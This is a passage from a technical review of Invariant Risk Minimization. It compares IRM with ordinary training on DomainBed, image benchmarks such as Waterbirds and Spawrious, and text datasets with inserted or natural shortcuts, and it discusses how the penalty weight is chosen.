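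Two methods from 2025 leave the classifier's role unchanged. Wang, Lai and Zhong train the penalty weight along with the model, which addresses only the second departure. Yoshida and Slavakis extrapolate the penalty to hypothetical environments but still compute it from derivatives with respect to a single multiplier. Both methods would have to test the predictor against a wider set of changes to rule out the mixed predictor.

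A richer class of classifiers is harder to handle in training. With a nonlinear head, a zero gradient no longer proves optimality, so the multiplier method and BLOC-IRM enforce only a necessary condition. The game's theorem does not rely on gradients, but its training procedure did not reach an equilibrium. None of the methods reliably finds the right Φ, and Gu and colleagues' result on variable selection suggests that no efficient method will do so in every case.

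No method in the table removes the third departure, and solving the constraint more exactly can make that departure worse. In the perturbed version of the two-bit model, sampling error gives the digit a coefficient of 0.51 in one environment and 0.49 in the other. IRMv1 with a moderate λ tolerates this difference. In the game with exact best responses, the two classifiers' coefficients on the digit would drift apart by 0.04 per round, as their coefficients on X2 do in the running example, because the procedure cannot distinguish sampling error from a real change.

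## Results without tuning on the test environment, and on text and images

Every method described so far requires choosing at least one setting, and on Colored MNIST that choice decides the outcome. IRMv1 still relies on colour when λ is too small and often returns a constant when λ is too large. A practitioner with only the training environments must choose λ without seeing how the model behaves in the test environment, where the relationship between colour and label reverses.

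### Why the training data cannot choose λ

The usual way to choose hyperparameters is to hold back part of the training data and keep the model that is most accurate on it. On Colored MNIST this rule favours the wrong model, because predicting from colour is correct for 85% of the held-back images, while predicting from a perfectly recognised digit is correct for 75%. Comparing penalised losses does not help either, because the lowest achievable loss never falls as λ increases, so this comparison always favours λ = 0.

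In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments. This is enough to show that a good λ exists, but the rule can't be applied to a new environment that has not yet supplied any data. Methods that adjust λ during training avoid the need to fix it in advance, but they still require other choices, such as the learning rate for λ.

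Another idea is to measure invariance on the training data and choose the most invariant model. Tang and Liu point out that researchers have no accepted measure of invariance and usually compare a method's accuracy in new environments with ERM's. Their score, CRIC, compares the average prediction in one environment with the average in another, after reweighting the second environment's inputs to match the first's. It then divides the result by the same quantity for the unprocessed input, so that ERM always scores 1 and lower scores mean more invariance.

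Tang and Liu acknowledge that a representation that outputs zero for every input has a perfect score of 0, so the score has to be weighed against accuracy, which brings back the choice it was meant to settle. The formula also divides by zero on the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, because the two labels are equally common and, by symmetry, the averages for the unprocessed input are zero in every environment. The calibration error that Wald and colleagues tried as a criterion for choosing models is more promising, but their evidence for it came from Colored MNIST.

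### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who also co-wrote the 2019 IRM paper, ran the first large comparison that addressed this problem, in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They argue that choosing the settings is itself a learning problem, and that an algorithm without a rule for choosing them is incomplete.

Their test suite, DomainBed, compares nine algorithms on seven image datasets. For each dataset, they held out one environment, trained on the others, and repeated this for every environment. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm. For IRM, λ ranged from 0.1 to 100,000 and the warm-up from 1 to 10,000 steps. They repeated the study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

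They applied three selection rules to the same runs:

- **Training validation** keeps the model with the highest accuracy on a held-back fifth of the training environments' data.
- **Leave-one-out** trains again with each training environment left out in turn, and keeps the settings with the highest average accuracy on the environment left out.
- **Test validation** keeps the model with the highest accuracy on a sample from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to benchmark. They limited it to 20 looks per algorithm and did not allow early stopping.

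The table gives the test accuracy in per cent, first for ERM and then for IRM.

| Selection rule | Average of seven datasets | Colored MNIST, average of three test environments | Colored MNIST, test at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training validation | 67.0 / 66.0 | 52.0 / 51.8 | 10.0 / 10.1 |
| Leave-one-out | 63.8 / 62.9 | 34.2 / 36.3 | 10.0 / 10.0 |
| Test validation | 68.9 / 69.2 | 58.5 / 70.2 | 30.0 / 65.2 |

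The last column shows the 2019 experiment. IRM scored 65.2%, close to the original result, so some of the 20 settings worked. But neither rule that uses only training data selected them, and with the settings those rules did select, IRM did no better than a model that always follows the colour.

The middle column is higher because it includes two easier cases. When the test environment has p = 0.1, for example, the training environments have p = 0.2 and p = 0.9. Predicting from colour is then correct only 45% of the time in training, so ERM learns to use the digit's shape and scores 72.7%.

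Leave-one-out fails on these easier cases too, for a reason specific to this dataset. With two training environments, holding one out leaves only one to train on, so IRM has nothing to compare. A model trained only at p = 0.2 learns to follow the colour and scores about 10% at p = 0.9, while one trained only at p = 0.9 learns the opposite rule and scores about 20% at p = 0.2. A model that has learned nothing scores 50% in both, so leave-one-out selects it. This probably explains why ERM and IRM scored only 46.0% and 49.3% when the test environment had p = 0.1.

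Even with test validation, IRM's accuracy on the other six datasets was about 1.8 points below ERM's on average, so its small lead in the overall average comes entirely from Colored MNIST. The largest gap was on DomainNet, which has 345 classes, where IRM reached 36.0% and ERM 41.6%. Worst-group training did even worse there, so the cause may not be specific to IRM.

One of the six, Terra Incognita, uses the camera-trap pictures that Beery and colleagues collected, and is the closest in the suite to the example of the cow on the beach. With training validation, IRM scored 47.9% and ERM 47.2%, a difference no larger than the standard error of IRM's score.

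A likely reason is that in most of these datasets, the environment changes the pictures but not the relation between a picture and its label. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that this is probably true of every dataset except Colored MNIST. When it is true, ERM and the exact objective agree if there is enough data, as they do for annotated photographs in general.

ERM was also a stronger baseline than in earlier papers. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a large pretrained network, ResNet-50, for every method and augmented the training photographs with random crops, colour changes and occasional conversion to grey. They describe augmentation as a way to remove features. Someone who guesses which features are spurious can therefore remove them without a penalty term, and for the same reason they did not allow augmentation on Colored MNIST.

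No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not rule out that one could. They also doubt that the datasets are realistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would label a few cartoons.

### An image comparison from 2026

*eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, from May 2026, reports baselines in which IRM shows both large gains and a large loss. All the models used ResNet-50, with 20 random combinations of settings drawn from DomainBed's ranges. Spawrious, the newer of the benchmarks, consists of generated pictures of dogs. In training, each breed tends to appear against certain backgrounds, and these pairings change in the test. Each breed appears mainly against one background in the easy version and two in the hard version. Each cell gives the average accuracy, then the accuracy on the worst group, which is the combination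 of label and spurious feature with the lowest accuracy.

| Benchmark | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 33.0% / 25.1% | 65.1% / 64.6% |
| Waterbirds | 62.9% / 23.7% | 89.2% / 84.4% |
| Spawrious, easy | 91.0% / 84.1% | 93.0% / 86.2% |
| Spawrious, hard | 77.4% / 54.9% | 64.7% / 35.2% |

The gains in the first two rows probably overstate the penalty's effect. ERM drew its training examples at random, while IRM drew equal numbers from each environment. On Waterbirds, four other methods with very different penalties used the same sampling as IRM, and all five reached a worst-group accuracy between 84.4% and 85.6%. This suggests that much of the gain over ERM came from the sampling.

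The experimenters also chose models by the mean of average accuracy and worst-group accuracy on validation data. That requires knowing the background of every validation image, which IRM's original setting does not assume. On hard Spawrious, IRM did far worse than ERM under the same sampling and model selection, while the other four methods' average accuracy stayed within about four points of ERM's.

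### Three kinds of shortcut in text

The clearest gains outside Colored MNIST come from text, in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (November 2026). Its experiments use three datasets: 100,000 Amazon book reviews that readers found helpful or unhelpful, 127,600 news articles on four topics (AG News), and 87,533 film descriptions that are either thrillers or romances (IMDB). In each, the experimenters built two training environments in which a shortcut is useful to different degrees, and a test set in which it misleads. They created the shortcut in three ways:

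1. **The label produces the shortcut.** They inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" before common words like "the" and "of". The inserted word matched the label 70% of the time in one environment, 90% in the other and never in the test. They also made 20% of the training labels noisy.
2. **A hidden variable produces both.** The hidden variable pushed some training labels towards its own value, and the inserted word copied it with an error rate of 1% in one environment and 10% in the other. In the test the word always contradicted the hidden variable, and the labels were clean.
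3. **Selection produces the link.** They inserted nothing and instead kept more of the examples in which an existing feature went with the label. For book reviews the feature was the star rating, and for the other two datasets the length of the text. The typical pairing made up 70% and 90% of the training environments and none of the test set.

A pretrained language model, DistilBERT, turned each text into 768 numbers. The experimenters kept DistilBERT fixed and trained only a linear layer on top, with either ERM or IRMv1. The table gives the test accuracy for ERM and then IRMv1.

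| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label | 11.7% / 67.2% | 41.7% / 79.8% | 14.7% / 72.8% |
| A hidden variable | 50.1% / 63.8% | 24.4% / 69.9% | 62.2% / 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% / 72.1% | 75.6% / 83.6% | 20.9% / 70.1% |

IRMv1 did 7 to 58 points better in all nine cases. On data like the training data, where the shortcut still worked, it did 2 to 12 points worse.

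The results for the hidden variable are less certain than the others. In the accuracies the paper reports from its search for λ, ERM beats every IRMv1 setting in all 12 comparisons involving a hidden variable, by 1 to 3 points, but the accompanying text describes IRMv1 as consistently ahead. On news topics, ERM's accuracy is 24.4% in the main results and between 78% and 88% in the search. The search figures average over two strengths of the shortcut, which hardly seems enough to explain the difference.

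The experiments also do not show how to choose λ without test data. The experimenters chose λ = 100 because it had the best or nearly the best test accuracy in 31 of 48 comparisons, so they used test data to select it. In most comparisons, the choice mattered little within the range they searched, from 50 to 125. But the same paper uses λ = 1,000 for another dataset and gets its best accuracy at λ = 10 on a third, so a practitioner with a new problem could not simply copy the value.

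The fixed encoder also helps IRMv1, because a linear layer with a few hundred weights per output cannot make the penalty vanish by memorising tens of thousands of noisy labels, as a large network can. The paper leaves training all the layers of a language model to future work.

### Strength, variation, prevalence and sample size

How much IRMv1 gains depends first on how the shortcut compares with the genuine signal. The text experiments show this by varying the label noise, which weakens the genuine signal and leaves the shortcut unchanged. When the label produced the shortcut, these were the test accuracies of ERM and of IRMv1 with λ = 100:

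| Dataset | No label noise | 25% label noise |
|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 41.2% / 67.6% | 6.1% / 67.2% |
| News topics | 80.7% / 73.3% | 30.9% / 80.5% |
| Film genres | 51.6% / 68.5% | 7.5% / 73.8% |

IRMv1's accuracy changed by at most seven points, and its advantage over ERM varied almost entirely because ERM got worse. On news topics without noise, the text alone predicted the topic well enough, and ERM did better than IRMv1, as it did on Colored MNIST without label noise.

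The same pattern appears with a naturally occurring shortcut. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* also uses short biographies labelled with a profession, in which gender correlates with profession. For ten pairs of professions, the experimenters sampled the biographies so that 99% of people in one training environment, and 80% in the other, had the more common gender for their profession. Everyone in the test set had the less common one. With 25% label noise added to make gender a competitive predictor, the average test accuracy was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRMv1.

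The gain averaged 44 points for the five pairs of similar professions, such as physician and nurse, and 27 points for the five dissimilar pairs, where the text reveals more about the job. For attorney and paralegal, IRMv1 raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still worse than guessing. For DJ and paralegal, it raised accuracy from 74.9% to 81.5%, but with a standard deviation of 14 points over three runs. ERM scored 70.6% with gender reversed in a single run with six professions, which left much less for an invariance method to correct. That run had no comparison with IRMv1.

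The second condition is that the shortcut varies between the training environments. In the text experiments, as on Colored MNIST, a small difference was often enough for IRMv1 to start discarding the shortcut, and its accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew.

A shortcut's prevalence, the share of examples that contain it, matters separately from its strength. In an experiment on film reviews, researchers put the name Morgan Freeman into some positive reviews and Adam Sandler into some negative ones. The name agreed with the sentiment every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. When 5% of the reviews contained a name, test accuracy was 73.9% for ERM and 74.5% for IRMv1 at its best λ. When 25% did, the accuracies were 71.7% and 72.8%.

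These averages hide part of the effect because they combine reviews with a helpful name, a misleading name and no added name. At a prevalence of 5%, a misleading name reduced ERM's accuracy to 57.4%, while IRMv1 with λ = 100 scored 67.1% on the same reviews. But IRMv1 scored 4 points lower than ERM on the unaltered reviews and 14 points lower on those with a helpful name. On positive reviews, its accuracy was 5 points higher with a misleading name than without one. So the penalty had made the model use the name in reverse instead of ignoring it, as IRM Games did with the colours.

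Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when It Works and When It Doesn't*, had already varied these factors on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In their experiments with an inserted bias, they changed how often the bias agreed with the label, the share of examples that contained it (10% to 100%) and the number of training examples (25,000 to 500,000). IRM's advantage over ERM depended on all three. The effect of sample size is consistent with the earlier comparison on variants of Colored MNIST.

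### Environments that nobody designed

IRMv1 gained most in experiments where researchers had built the environments so that a known shortcut varied between them. Dranker and colleagues tested IRM in increasingly realistic settings, starting with synthetic data and a synthetic bias, then inserting a bias into real data, and finally using real data with its own biases. One of these natural biases was the number of words two sentences share, which is a misleading clue to whether one follows from the other. In the realistic settings, IRM improved only slightly on ERM.

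*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* summarises a related result from the same work, in which IRM had limited benefit when the environments were simply the genres of the text, and did better when they were designed to differ in how common a known bias was. The paper also reports that Koh and colleagues, who built the WILDS collection, found no consistent advantage for IRM over ordinary training.

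When data is pooled from several sources, each source can serve as an environment. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, study what happens when the link between source and label changes after training. In one of their examples, a hospital first collects notes mainly from patients with a substance problem and later from everyone. A model can recognise the hospital from the style or acronyms in its notes and overestimate how common the problem is there.

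They simulated this with three text datasets by making positive labels about four times as common in one source as in the other, and reversing this in the test. They drew 16 random combinations of settings per method and chose among them by worst-group accuracy on validation data, where the groups are combinations of source and label. These are the worst-group accuracies in the reversed test, averaged over five runs:

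| Method | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Mortality from clinical notes | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| IRM | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Discarding examples | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

IRM's gains of 0.02 and 0.03 are no larger than the standard deviation between runs. Other penalty methods did about as well as IRM, and results were similar when the "source" was the patient's sex or the genre of the text. ERM still did poorly when the test data were used to choose when to stop training.

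The definition of invariance suggests why IRM has so little effect here. Each source is an environment, and since the sources and labels are balanced overall, about 80% of the labels are positive in one and 20% in the other. When label frequencies differ like this, even a genuine sign of drug abuse fails IRM's condition unless it identifies the label without error. A representation that reveals the source, like the one that keeps the date in the corner of the photographs, satisfies the condition, so the model can still use the source as a shortcut.

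The simplest remedy Tan and colleagues tried worked best. It discards training examples until positive labels are equally common in both sources, then trains with ERM. Like IRM, it requires a source label for every example.
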